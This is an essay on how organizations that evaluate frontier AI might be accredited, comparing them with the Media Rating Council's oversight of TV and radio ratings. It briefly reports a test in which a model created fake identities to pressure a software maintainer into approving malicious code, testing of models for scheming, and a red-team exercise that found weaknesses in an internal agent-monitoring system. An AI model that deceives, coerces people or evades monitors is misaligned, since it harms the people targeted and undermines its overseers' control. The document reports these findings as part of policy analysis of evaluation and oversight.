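# Accrediting the organizations that evaluate frontier AI systems: lessons from media measurement

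## What accreditation is, and who evaluates frontier AI today

Accreditation is a formal finding that an organization is competent and independent enough to do a defined task. The accrediting body renews the finding from time to time and can withdraw it. Laboratories that test drinking water are commonly accredited, as are many firms that inspect machinery or audit factories. The organizations that test frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, have no settled accreditation scheme. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls the accreditation and standard-setting bodies around AI evaluation "nascent". In 2026 California passed a law to officially recognize organizations that evaluate AI, and members of Congress proposed to license them.

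A developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains AI models. An evaluator is an outside organization that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. An accreditor decides whether an evaluator is fit to do that work. Accreditation matters because hardly anyone who reads an evaluation can repeat it. Legislators and customers who use the findings depend on the evaluator's skill and independence from the developer, and an accreditor can check both without redoing the evaluation.

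### Accreditation and its neighbours

Suppose a water company sends samples to a laboratory to find out how much lead is in a town's supply. An accreditor's assessors visit the laboratory, watch the chemists work, check the instruments, and accredit it if they conclude that it can measure lead in water. The accreditation covers only that test, so the assessors have to come back if the laboratory also wants to be accredited to test for pesticides.

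Certification is a statement that a product, a person or a management system meets a written standard. A certifier might certify a water company's record-keeping or a brand of filter. Registration puts a laboratory on an official list and attaches some duties to it, but nobody tests the laboratory's skill first. Designation is official recognition that a laboratory may seek, perhaps because customers prefer it, but does not need in order to sell tests. A licence is permission that a laboratory must have by law to sell tests.

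People often confuse accreditation with certification. ILAC (2018), an international association of accreditors, warned in a brochure that a certificate under ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, does not by itself show that a laboratory produces accurate results. An AI evaluator could likewise keep excellent records and still run tests that miss what a model can do.

Accreditors themselves follow standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The American accreditor ANAB's page on *ISO/IEC 17011* explains that this standard sets requirements for accreditors' competence, consistency and impartiality. Accreditors then apply a different standard to each kind of body they accredit. UKAS (2020), the British national accreditor, uses ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection bodies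 and ISO/IEC 17021 for certifiers that audit management systems. Those bodies in turn test, inspect or certify the companies that sell products and services.

AI evaluation fits more than one of these categories. A test with a fixed score resembles laboratory work. Judging whether a developer's safety case is sound is closer to inspection, which, according to ANSI, the American standards institute, often relies on professional judgement rather than purely measurable data. There is also ISO/IEC 17029, which the French accreditor Cofrac lists for validation and verification on its page *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*. An evaluator that does several kinds of work might need several accreditations.

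### What an evaluation produces

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do serious harm, such as by helping someone make a weapon or break into a network. It yields scores and a judgement about what they imply. Evaluators also watch a model's ability to do AI research, because a model that speeds up the building of its successors leaves outsiders less time to notice trouble. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, assessed this ability in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks (standard test sets), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible, and ran a few tasks of its own. A short summary of the assessment appeared in the system card, the document that Anthropic publishes with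 a new model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording.

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to act against the intentions of its developer or users. It produces a description of the model's behaviour and sometimes an estimate of the resulting risk. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Anthropic disclosed this, according to a news item accompanying Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of misaligned behaviour by AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to their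 most capable internal models.

An audit of safety practices examines the company more than the model, and ends in a written opinion or a list of faults. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The staff survey behind the argument was too small and too coarse, and Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a negative one. Some audits are more hands-on. In one exercise included in METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

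### The evaluators and the terms of their access

Few organizations evaluate frontier AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter outside audits, names four specialized private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government agencies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute.

METR has the best-documented finances. It is funded mainly by donations, from sources including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses, which would otherwise be a considerable expense. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million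 in commitments over six months, so an evaluator can evidently raise substantial funding without charging developers, at least while philanthropists remain interested.

Apollo Research, which began in London on philanthropic grants, is best known for testing whether models scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). SecureBio is a grant-funded nonprofit that focuses on biological risks, such as whether a model could help someone produce a dangerous virus. Irregular is a security company backed by venture capital that tests what models can do in cyberattacks. Taxpayers fund the two government bodies, CAISI and the UK institute. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and focuses on national-security risks. The UK institute tests for both dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour, and is also one of METR's funders. Both have tested models under voluntary agreements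 with developers.

Besides the problem of money, all of these bodies depend on developers for access. Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers hold the data, the logs and the models, and so largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it and what the public learns. Some developers have withheld details of their models or given evaluators very little time. Evaluators also have no agreed norm to appeal to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the scope of outside assessments or on how evaluators should disclose results.

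In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had started on these terms and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication but kept the right to redact material in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

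These are better terms than most evaluators have had. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before a review begins, so that a developer cannot narrow them once the findings become awkward. Kalkar and colleagues are warier, and see embedding as a drift towards evaluation on the developers' terms and for the developers' purposes. Their concern is reasonable, because even generous access is still something a company has chosen to offer.

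### METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

METR's most ambitious assessment so far shows that an evaluator can learn a lot under such an arrangement, though little of it may reach the public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined only whether AI was speeding up the company's own AI research, and by how much. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began two months before Anthropic announced the terms above. The redaction rights were much wider, allowing Anthropic to remove any non-public information.

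METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, without payment, and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. Anthropic also supplied measures from several stages of training, figures for computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's own list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The scores for those models were therefore Anthropic's own.

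Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's central analysis, the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

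METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model, did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% by considering the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone, whether human or AI, raises the pace by a factor of about 1.46, while doubling both inputs doubles it. A company has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments when its researchers become more productive, and once Tadepalli allows for that, AI's share drops below half.

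Outsiders can have that argument using a published formula, but settling it would take data that Anthropic removed. By METR's account, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. That defence is plausible, since rivals would want to know how to speed up their research, but it also means that the most evidence will be withheld where the findings matter most.

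Readers can follow METR's reasoning about the index, see how much the answer changes under other assumptions, and learn roughly what kind of evidence is behind each redaction, but they cannot test the unreleased models, examine the redacted measures, or tell whether another competent team would have drawn the same conclusion from them. Even Cotra (2026), a colleague at METR, worked only from the public version when she argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

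The same access did allow METR to correct the public record on one point, which nobody could have done from the public version alone. Anthropic had stated publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators there. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

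### Conflict of interest and capture

A conflict of interest exists when someone who must judge impartially has a stake that could sway their judgement, whether or not it does. METR disclosed a clear case during the Anthropic assessment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. An evaluator's need for access creates a less clear-cut conflict. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, and a colleague's review cannot remove that pressure because the whole organization shares it. Midway through the same project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

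Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer's decisions come to favour the interests of those it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because an overseer may depend on an industry for information, recruits or income, and start to see problems as the industry does. An accreditor gives outsiders a way to check evaluators for capture, but developers may have reason to influence the accreditor too.

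Media measurement is a useful comparison because ratings services such as Nielsen also measure other companies' performance from outside, by estimating how many people watch or listen. Through the Media Rating Council, which has accredited American ratings services since the 1960s, broadcasters help judge the services that measure them.

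## How the Media Rating Council began and how it accredits a ratings service

In the early 1960s, American ratings services estimated audiences from samples of homes. Some households wrote down what they watched or heard in a diary, and others let the service attach a meter to the set. Stations and advertisers bought the results and used them to price advertising, but could hardly check them because the services treated their methods as trade secrets. There was also little competition; according to Time, A. C. Nielsen collected 90% of the money spent on national radio and television ratings.

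### The Harris hearings

Oren Harris, an Arkansas congressman, chaired the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce and its investigations subcommittee. In 1960 he asked the president of the American Statistical Association to have experts examine the ratings services' methods. The experts concluded that all seven services they studied were doing a reasonably good technical job. But according to *Chains of Gold* (Buzzard, 1990), members of the subcommittee complained that the statisticians had spent only one day at each company and had taken its word for what it did.

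The subcommittee's own investigators then interviewed people across the industry. Public hearings ran from March 1963 to September 1964, with 30 days of testimony that filled 1,714 pages, according to Hugh Beville's *Audience Ratings* (1988). Beville was a broadcasting researcher who later ran the Council.

The worst offenders were two small services, Videodex and Colon, which largely invented their reports. Videodex gave up its national sample of 9,200 homes in 1958, but sold the ABC network a national study the following year. Colon listed staff who did not exist and issued reports without doing any surveys.

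Nielsen's faults were less crude, but they affected far more money. Its field staff had given away the names of seventy families in its supposedly secret sample, and investigators confronted its executives with them. Anyone with such a list could have tried to influence what those families watched. In one case, Nielsen claimed a sample of 205 diaries but could produce only 123. The diaries it threw out in Louisville accounted for 26% of the data credited to nonsubscribing stations, but only 5% of the data credited to subscribers. Nielsen's executives said that radio diaries had to be complete to be usable, but that does not explain why subscribers lost so much less. Nielsen also paid field staff by the amount of usable film they collected from the meters, so many set the recorders to pick up only the stronger stations.

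Investigators discovered this by asking for the diaries themselves and talking to field staff. A statistician would not have found it by reading a description of Nielsen's methods. The American Research Bureau (ARB, later Arbitron), Nielsen's main rival in local ratings, did better on the same check, producing all 160 diaries in its reported sample.

### Why Congress left the work to the industry

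By the start of April 1963, legislators were talking strongly of regulation, according to the trade weekly Television Digest (1963). In May, the National Association of Broadcasters proposed a council that would set standards for ratings services, audit them and accredit those that passed. By the end of the year, its founders had incorporated the Broadcast Rating Council, as it was then called. According to Broadcasting's *Baker to direct Broadcast Rating Council* (1963), its chairman was Donald McGannon of Westinghouse Broadcasting, who also chaired the association's research committee.

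The subcommittee therefore had a working alternative to government regulation when it presented its conclusions in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Broadcast ratings* (1966). It advised against a law "at this time at least", arguing that a regulator would be an unnecessary burden on the federal government and would probably achieve no more than effective regulation by the industry. The subcommittee did not expect ratings services to reform themselves, but it thought they might accept outside oversight "as a necessary evil". This arrangement is usually called self-regulation, although in practice the ratings services' customers were to regulate them.

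The subcommittee also asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to act against deceptive uses of ratings, and Congress to keep watching the industry. The trade commission had already ordered Nielsen, another service called Pulse, and ARB's parent company to stop misrepresenting the accuracy of their figures. The subcommittee credited the improvements of the previous three years "primarily, if not entirely" to its own work. That seems fair, because according to Beville, broadcasters and advertisers had each drawn up plans to test the ratings in the 1950s and neither plan came to anything.

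The new Council also raised an antitrust question, because competing broadcasters who agree on which suppliers are acceptable can end up organizing a boycott of the rest. According to *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (Ivie, 2009), the Justice Department reviewed the plan and concluded in a letter of 16 July 1964 that it did not violate antitrust law. Ivie, the Council's chief executive, mentions no conditions attached to that letter.

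The Department of Justice gave fuller reasons in 2008, when it reviewed a draft code of conduct for the Council. It accepted that an association of customers could audit and accredit its suppliers "with appropriate safeguards", and noted the Council's assurance that participation was voluntary. The code, which the Council adopted that December, contains several protections for suppliers. The Council's policy is to accredit any service that applies, meets the requirements and follows the code. Unaccredited services can still sell their ratings, and members can still buy them. The Council's members would therefore take a legal risk if they agreed among themselves to buy only accredited ratings.

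### What the Minimum Standards require

The Council's Minimum Standards took effect on 31 March 1964. They had two parts, one on ethics and operations and one on disclosure, and the Council later added a third on electronic delivery of data. The opening rule required each service to "try constantly to control bias and distortion", as the advertising magazine Sponsor (1964) reported. That rule gives an auditor little to check, but many of the others are much more precise. Several in the 1999 edition, which Ivie attached to his testimony, directly address the abuses of the early 1960s.

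| Problem in the early 1960s | Rule in the 1999 edition |
|---|---|
| Nielsen claimed more diaries than it could produce | Each report must show how many homes or people the service selected and how many gave usable data |
| Nielsen discarded more of the data credited to nonsubscribers | The service must mark each rejected diary with the reason and keep it for at least eleven months |
| Field staff gave away the names of sample families | The service may disclose names only to the auditors, to the Council in a hearing, or to another legitimate research organization for work on methods |
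| Field staff set meters to favour strong stations | Field staff must have detailed written instructions and know that auditors will check their work, but not when or where |
| Nielsen presented audience totals as exact to one hundred homes | Each report must give standard errors, a measure of the uncertainty that comes from sampling, and explain them in plain language |

Other rules guard against stations distorting their own ratings. A ratings service must try to keep station employees and their households out of its samples. If the service learns that a station ran an unusual promotion that may have inflated the station's ratings, it must describe the promotion in the report.

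None of these rules requires a particular method or sets a maximum error or a minimum response rate. A service with a poor method could therefore pass if it described the method honestly and followed it. Buzzard records a quip from the Council's early years that it "measured honesty, not sanity". The Council could also accredit services that used diaries alongside services that used meters.

The Council has since become more demanding. Ivie explains that it also considers whether response rates and similar figures are reasonable for the method a service has chosen. Under the 2008 code, members may consider their professional judgement and how customers will use the data, and no single vote sets a precedent. The Council can therefore reject a service that faithfully follows a bad method, but its decisions are harder to predict, and a member with something to gain can more easily present a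 commercial preference as a technical one.

### From application to vote

A ratings service applies for accreditation of a particular product, such as its radio ratings for one city. It states how it expects customers to use the data and agrees to five conditions listed by Beville: to give the Council complete information, comply substantially with the standards, run the service as it has described it to customers, accept audits, and pay for them. A service new to the process can ask for a preliminary assessment, which should reveal obvious problems before the full audit.

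An accounting firm carries out the audit under contract to the Council. In 2009, Ernst & Young audited all the services that relied on samples or surveys, using a team that did no other work. Ivie said in Broadcasting+Cable's *Built With Accuracy in Mind* that many companies had offered to help with audits, and that he turned away any that were not accounting firms. The auditors examine how the service chooses and recruits its sample, how accurate its meters or diaries are, how it edits the data and calculates the ratings, and what it tells customers. They also audit outside contractors. Buzzard reports that in the Council's early years, auditors made surprise visits to thirty field locations a year.

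The audit produces a report of up to 400 pages. The auditors present a draft to an audit committee of member companies with an interest in that medium, and the ratings service can reply in writing. The Council's staff then recommend a decision, and the committee votes. The executive director passes the committee's recommendation and his own assessment to the larger operating committee for that medium, and then to the board, where every member company has a seat. The board makes the final decision. If the executive director disagrees with the committees, he must call a board meeting to discuss the difference.

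A service that disagrees with the committee about its method can argue its case, and if the Council denies, suspends or withdraws accreditation, the service can ask for a formal hearing within the Council. The code provides for outside arbitration only when someone has accused a member or a service of breaking the code, so a service that loses an argument about sampling cannot appeal to an independent expert. In Beville's day, when a station complained about a ratings service, the Council offered informal, non-binding mediation.

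Accreditation lets the service print the Council's double-checkmark logo on the product. The auditors return at least once a year, and a material change of method also leads to a new review, according to the trade site PPC Land. Under the Minimum Standards, the service must warn subscribers in advance of any change that could significantly affect the ratings and estimate the size of the effect. Since 2008, a service that wants to replace an accredited product that the market trades on is supposed to complete an audit and a committee review before launching the replacement. The Council prefers that the replacement also receive full accreditation before launch, but under the code the service decides when to launch.

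### Who sees the report

Members, the auditors and the ratings service see the audit report, and members must sign a confidentiality agreement. The Council's staff and auditors can agree to keep a trade secret from the members, who then receive only a general description of that part of the audit. The Council may tell the public only that it has granted, denied, suspended or withdrawn accreditation, unless the ratings service and the auditor both consent to its disclosing more.

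Ivie defends keeping audits confidential, arguing that publication could expose a service's proprietary techniques and damage its business. Anthropic gave much the same reason for redacting METR's assessment. In that case the public still received a partial argument, whereas the Council normally publishes no findings. However, senior researchers at dozens of companies that rely on the ratings can read a Council audit, and they know how to criticize the ratings. The Minimum Standards also require services to give all their customers a good deal of information about methods and response rates.

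### What it costs and how long it takes

In August 1964, months after the Minimum Standards took effect, the Council and the ratings services had still not agreed on what audits would cost or who would pay, according to Broadcasting (1964). Under the arrangement they reached, which has lasted, the ratings service pays for its audit, but the Council hires the auditor and collects only the direct cost. A service therefore cannot choose a lenient auditor, and the Council earns nothing by pleasing a service.

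The Council's own income comes from its members. Annual dues rose from $7,500 in 1964 to $12,500 in 2009, a large fall after inflation. Companies with revenue below $10 million paid half. With about 115 seats on the board in 2009, dues could have brought in at most about $1.4 million.

According to Beville, audit fees totaled nearly $4 million over the Council's first two decades, and the audits took about 6,000 hours of work a year. PPC Land reports that a single audit can now cost a large company hundreds of thousands of dollars and that smaller providers complain about the expense. The services can pass the cost on to their subscribers, as Beville says they did.

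The time accreditation takes varies widely, as Ivie's exhibits show for Arbitron's Portable People Meter, a device that volunteers carry to record which stations they hear. In Riverside, California, the Council reviewed the first audit in August 2008 and granted accreditation straight away. In Houston, Arbitron began with a preliminary assessment in 2004 and won accreditation in January 2007, eleven months after the Council had reviewed the audit. In Philadelphia, the Council had reviewed three audits by December 2009 but had not yet granted accreditation.

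### Who votes, and the charge of capture

Ratings services cannot join the Council, according to both Ivie's testimony and the code, which also excludes pure consulting firms. Membership is open to advertisers, advertising agencies, and media companies that use audience research, including internet companies. These rules prevent Nielsen from voting on its own accreditation, but they let a television network vote on the company that counts the network's viewers.

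A station can have a financial reason to vote against accrediting a more accurate ratings service. If a new meter shows that the station has fewer viewers than the old diaries suggested, the station would lose advertising money once ads were priced on the new figures. The usual answer is that buyers and sellers of advertising have opposing interests. A network gains from a method that counts too many viewers, while an advertiser pays for viewers who were not there, so neither should be able to skew the method very far when both take part in the decision.

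For at least the first twenty years, advertisers had no seat on the board. They and the agencies sent observers to board meetings and sat on some working committees. Beville's membership list for 1984 has seventeen organizations, all of them broadcasters, cable interests, firms that sold airtime for stations, or their trade associations. An episode from 1963 hints at what a sellers' body might prefer. Harris's staff proposed that services publish each rating as a range instead of a single number, and the broadcasters' rating council was "basically against" it, according to Television Digest (1963).

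By 2005 the by-laws gave agencies and advertisers full membership, but most of the seventeen membership groups listed in the by-laws were still sellers of some kind. Ivie says the voting policy limits the influence of any one company or industry segment, and that staff try to have every segment represented on audit committees. He doesn't describe any rule that gives buyers and sellers equal votes.

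Their interests do conflict in practice. In the late 1960s, ARB redrew the boundaries of local television markets and added more detail about who was watching. Agencies liked the new reports, Buzzard writes, while stations objected because the changes gave them lower numbers to sell. But there are matters on which the two sides do not balance each other:

- **Rivalry among sellers.** A method that undercounts one network's viewers and overcounts another's may leave advertisers indifferent, as long as the total is about right. The networks then have to check each other, and a small broadcaster may have few allies.
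- **The price of accuracy.** After the hearings, ARB doubled its local samples and raised its prices by 50–60%. Stations cancelled their subscriptions and came back partly because they feared regulation. Buyers also pay for ratings, so they too may settle for a smaller sample.
- **Money outside the Council.** Broadcasters paid about 85% of the cost of ratings in the 1980s. Beville recalls an earlier ratings service, the Cooperative Analysis of Broadcasting, which advertisers had founded. The networks came to pay most of its bills, and when its survival was in question they shut it down, although most of the advertisers and agencies wanted to keep it.

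Ivie answers the charge of capture mainly by pointing to the Council's procedures. Member companies generally send their top researchers, not their sales or marketing executives. Members vote after an outside firm has done a detailed audit, and they must attend most of the review meeting to vote. A member with a vested interest may join the discussion but not vote. The Council keeps a written record of votes and does not reveal how individual members voted. Ivie adds that the trade commission wrote in support of the accreditation process in 2005, and that congressional committees that examined it around that time asked for no changes.

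These precautions are sensible, but the rule on vested interests does not address the main problem. The code's examples of conflicts include shared ownership, joint marketing deals and lawsuits between a member and a ratings service, but not a station's ordinary wish for higher ratings. If that wish counted as a conflict, almost every member would have to abstain. The code states that members may have commercial interests in the outcome but should still be objective.

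Because the audits are confidential, the charge is hard to prove or disprove. The Council has denied accreditation to large services, so it does not approve them automatically. But when it rejects a new method that would cost some of its members money, outsiders cannot tell whether it did so because the method was bad or because those members didn't want it.

In AI evaluation, the broadcaster's counterpart is the developer, which benefits when an evaluator makes its model look safe. The advertiser's counterpart is harder to find. It would have to lose money when an evaluator misses a danger, as an insurer or a large business customer might, and know enough to argue about test methods. An accreditor that gave votes only to developers would resemble the Council of 1984, but would lack even the rivalry over market share that gives broadcasters a reason to catch each other's exaggerations.

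### What voluntary accreditation has meant

No law requires a ratings service to seek accreditation, and a service that fails an audit can keep selling its ratings. By December 2009, Arbitron was selling its new meter ratings in more than twenty radio markets, and the Council had accredited the ratings in two of those markets. In the others, Arbitron had discontinued its older diary reports or was about to, so stations could not stay with the older reports. Nielsen likewise kept selling its television ratings after the Council suspended their accreditation in 2021.

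Even so, services keep applying. Ivie counted more than thirty-five products in the process in 2005 and over fifty in 2009, and PPC Land puts the number with active accreditation at about 110 in mid-2026. One reason is that buyers and sellers often make accreditation a condition in their contracts for what an advertiser will be billed. Beville also thought that the services' staff worked more carefully when they knew an auditor might check their work. He had run the Council for a decade and was not a neutral judge, but he says the services themselves acknowledged the effect.

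Contracts put little pressure on a service that has no competitor. Senator Conrad Burns made this point at a 2005 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 1372, the FAIR Ratings Act* (2011). He said television companies that doubted Nielsen's figures had no other service to turn to, because Nielsen was "the only game in town". Burns thought the Council was the right body to oversee Nielsen because Nielsen's customers ran it, but he wanted to give it "some teeth" by making its audits compulsory.

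## The people-meter disputes of 2004 to 2010

Burns held his 2005 hearing because Nielsen was changing how it measured local television, and the measured audiences of several broadcasters had suddenly fallen. A few years later Arbitron changed how it measured radio, with similar results. In both cases the Council found faults in the new method, and the ratings service kept selling the new figures in markets where it had no accreditation.

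### From diaries to local people meters

People often filled in Nielsen's weekly diaries from memory, days after watching. In some markets Nielsen combined the diaries with electronic meters, which recorded the channel in a separate group of homes. *Sunbeam Television Corp. v. Nielsen Media Research, Inc* (Judge Hill, 2013) describes how the local people meter replaced both. It records the channel, and each member of the household presses a personal button on a remote control while watching. Nielsen had used this system for its national ratings since 1987. Advertisers wanted it locally because it showed them the next day who had watched, whereas diaries covered only a few designated weeks a year.

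Switching from diaries to meters was likely to change ratings even if nobody watched anything different. Someone filling in a diary on Sunday may remember a favourite show on a well-known station and forget twenty minutes of a cable channel, but a meter can record both.

News Corporation's local Fox stations carried relatively many shows aimed at Black viewers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Political Opposites Costar in a TV Ratings Drama*, early people-meter data in 2004 suggested that these stations had fewer viewers than previously thought. Fox said the sample undercounted Black viewers. Nielsen said many of them had moved to cable channels such as Black Entertainment Television, whose ratings had soared and which supported the new meters. Either explanation would account for Fox's lower ratings, so the drop alone could not show who was right.

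### Who paid for "Don't Count Us Out"

A coalition called Don't Count Us Out became the public face of the opposition. SourceWatch's *Don't Count Us Out*, a page on an advocacy wiki, cites a National Journal report that public-relations firms hired by News Corporation had organized the coalition. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nielsen Advertising Is Opposed* (2004), citing unnamed sources, put the company's contribution at more than $2 million by June 2004. One of the firms, Glover Park, later presented the campaign as a case study on its website. According to Next TV's *Glover Park*, Nielsen cited this as proof that the coalition had always served News Corporation. A coalition member replied that it had "always readily discussed" the company's support. According to MediaPost's *Real Media Riffs* (2004), reporters at the time had found the coalition much less forthcoming.

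The president of the Hispanic Federation and the New York state chair of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, attended the coalition's launch. In its launch statement, published by HispanicAd, the coalition said that in a New York test the new meters had undercounted top-rated programs among Black and Latino viewers by as much as 25%, and had recorded over 60% fewer viewers for several programs than the existing system had. This comparison shows an undercount only if the old ratings were right. Minority leaders were divided over the meters. That September Jesse Jackson called them "a step in the right direction" (*Jackson Backing People Meters*, Daily Research News Online, 2004).

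The Council asked its members in June to stop stirring up opposition, because the campaign might discourage Black and Latino households from joining Nielsen's samples, which would have worsened the problem the campaign was about. WARC reported that the Council was about to rebuke Fox's station group, one of its members. The by-laws of June 2005, which Ivie later gave to Congress, forbid members to fund public advertising meant to influence survey participation, although members can submit proposed campaigns to the Council for approval.

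### What the Council decided

The Council had found problems with the local people meter well before News Corporation objected. Nielsen introduced the meter in Boston in 2001, and the Council denied it accreditation after the first audit. Nielsen kept selling the ratings, though most local broadcasters did not use them. It won accreditation in the fall of 2002 after making extensive changes. The Council's television committee then advised Nielsen to wait for accreditation before selling the new ratings anywhere else, but Nielsen did not wait, according to Ivie's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee.

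| Market | On sale from | Council's decisions by July 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 3 June 2004 | Withheld in May and August 2004; conditional accreditation in October |
| Los Angeles | 8 July 2004 | Conditional accreditation in August 2004 |
| Chicago | 5 August 2004 | Conditional accreditation in October 2004 |
| San Francisco | 30 September 2004 | Conditional accreditation in March 2005; full accreditation in May |
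| Philadelphia and Washington | 30 June 2005 | None; audits still under way |

Conditional accreditation was a new status that let Nielsen use the Council's logo while the committee monitored its progress in fixing particular faults. In New York these included errors in recording people's race and origin. Ivie said the committee thought the new system was more accurate than the old one but wanted the market to know it was unfinished. The Council also found that the old New York service had deteriorated while Nielsen was introducing the new one, so the old figures were a poor benchmark.

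Nielsen launched its people-meter service in Chicago, San Francisco, Philadelphia and Washington before the Council had audited it there. In May 2005 Tribune Broadcasting and 17 other broadcasters asked Nielsen to postpone the Philadelphia and Washington launches. Nielsen refused and turned down the Council's offers of a meeting or mediation. On 28 June the Council's board recommended that Nielsen not launch in any new market until an audit was complete. Two days later Nielsen launched in both cities.

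### The argument over faults

The most serious technical complaint was about "faults". Nielsen could drop a household from a day's ratings if a set was on and nobody had pressed a button, or if someone had unplugged the meter. Patrick Mullen, Tribune's president, told the committee that nearly a third of the Black and Hispanic men aged 18 to 34 in New York's sample were missing from the ratings on an average day in one week of July 2005.

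Gale Metzger, a former Nielsen employee who had developed a rival ratings system, gave a plausible explanation that had little to do with race itself. Faults were more common in homes with more people and television sets. About 11% of white households had five or more people, compared with 20% of Black households and almost 30% of Hispanic ones. A meter that worked badly in large households would lose a disproportionate number of Black and Hispanic viewers, even if Nielsen had recruited them in the right numbers.

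Kathy Crawford, who bought local advertising for the agency MindShare, called the fault rates "a red herring". She said similar failures were even more common in the older system of meters and diaries, which many of the same Council members had voted to accredit. Up to 14% of the diaries that came back were unusable, and other households never returned theirs. She suggested broadcasters had tolerated those failures because diaries gave them higher ratings.

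Ivie pointed out that most faults happened while someone was watching, and that households with many faults used television more than others, so dropping those households removed heavy viewers. A household might fail to complete a diary because someone was busy or had trouble writing, reasons less closely related to how much television it watched. One fault could therefore distort the ratings more than one missing diary. This justified a separate standard for the meters, but it did not show that the diaries were more accurate overall.

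Ceril Shagrin, a Univision executive who chaired the Council's television committee and had spent 27 years at Nielsen, said faults could also change the ratings when nobody's viewing had changed. This could happen if twenty fewer young men in New York supplied usable data on Tuesday than on Monday. Nielsen accepted that faults needed fixing, and was coaching households and offering them incentives. But it pointed out that the new samples were larger and included more Black and Hispanic viewers. In July 2005 the Council still considered faults a reason to keep several markets on conditional accreditation.

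### The FAIR Ratings Act

Burns's bill, the FAIR Ratings Act, would have required Council accreditation before a service could sell new ratings. Mullen supported it because Tribune had to use Nielsen's ratings and had failed to persuade Nielsen to wait. Metzger added that the networks had lost much of their influence over Nielsen. In the 1960s each of the three networks had a research department of about a hundred people, but by 2005 a network's department was more likely to have ten people and no budget of its own. He argued that only the Council was left to hold Nielsen accountable.

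Susan Whiting, Nielsen's chief executive, replied that no company would develop an expensive service that it might have to run for a year or more without revenue, and that new competitors would suffer most. Metzger disagreed, saying that accreditation would have helped his small company show buyers that it had a good product. Ivie said an audit might take about a month, and that the long delays came from fixing the problems auditors found. One unnamed service had spent almost a decade in the process without full accreditation.

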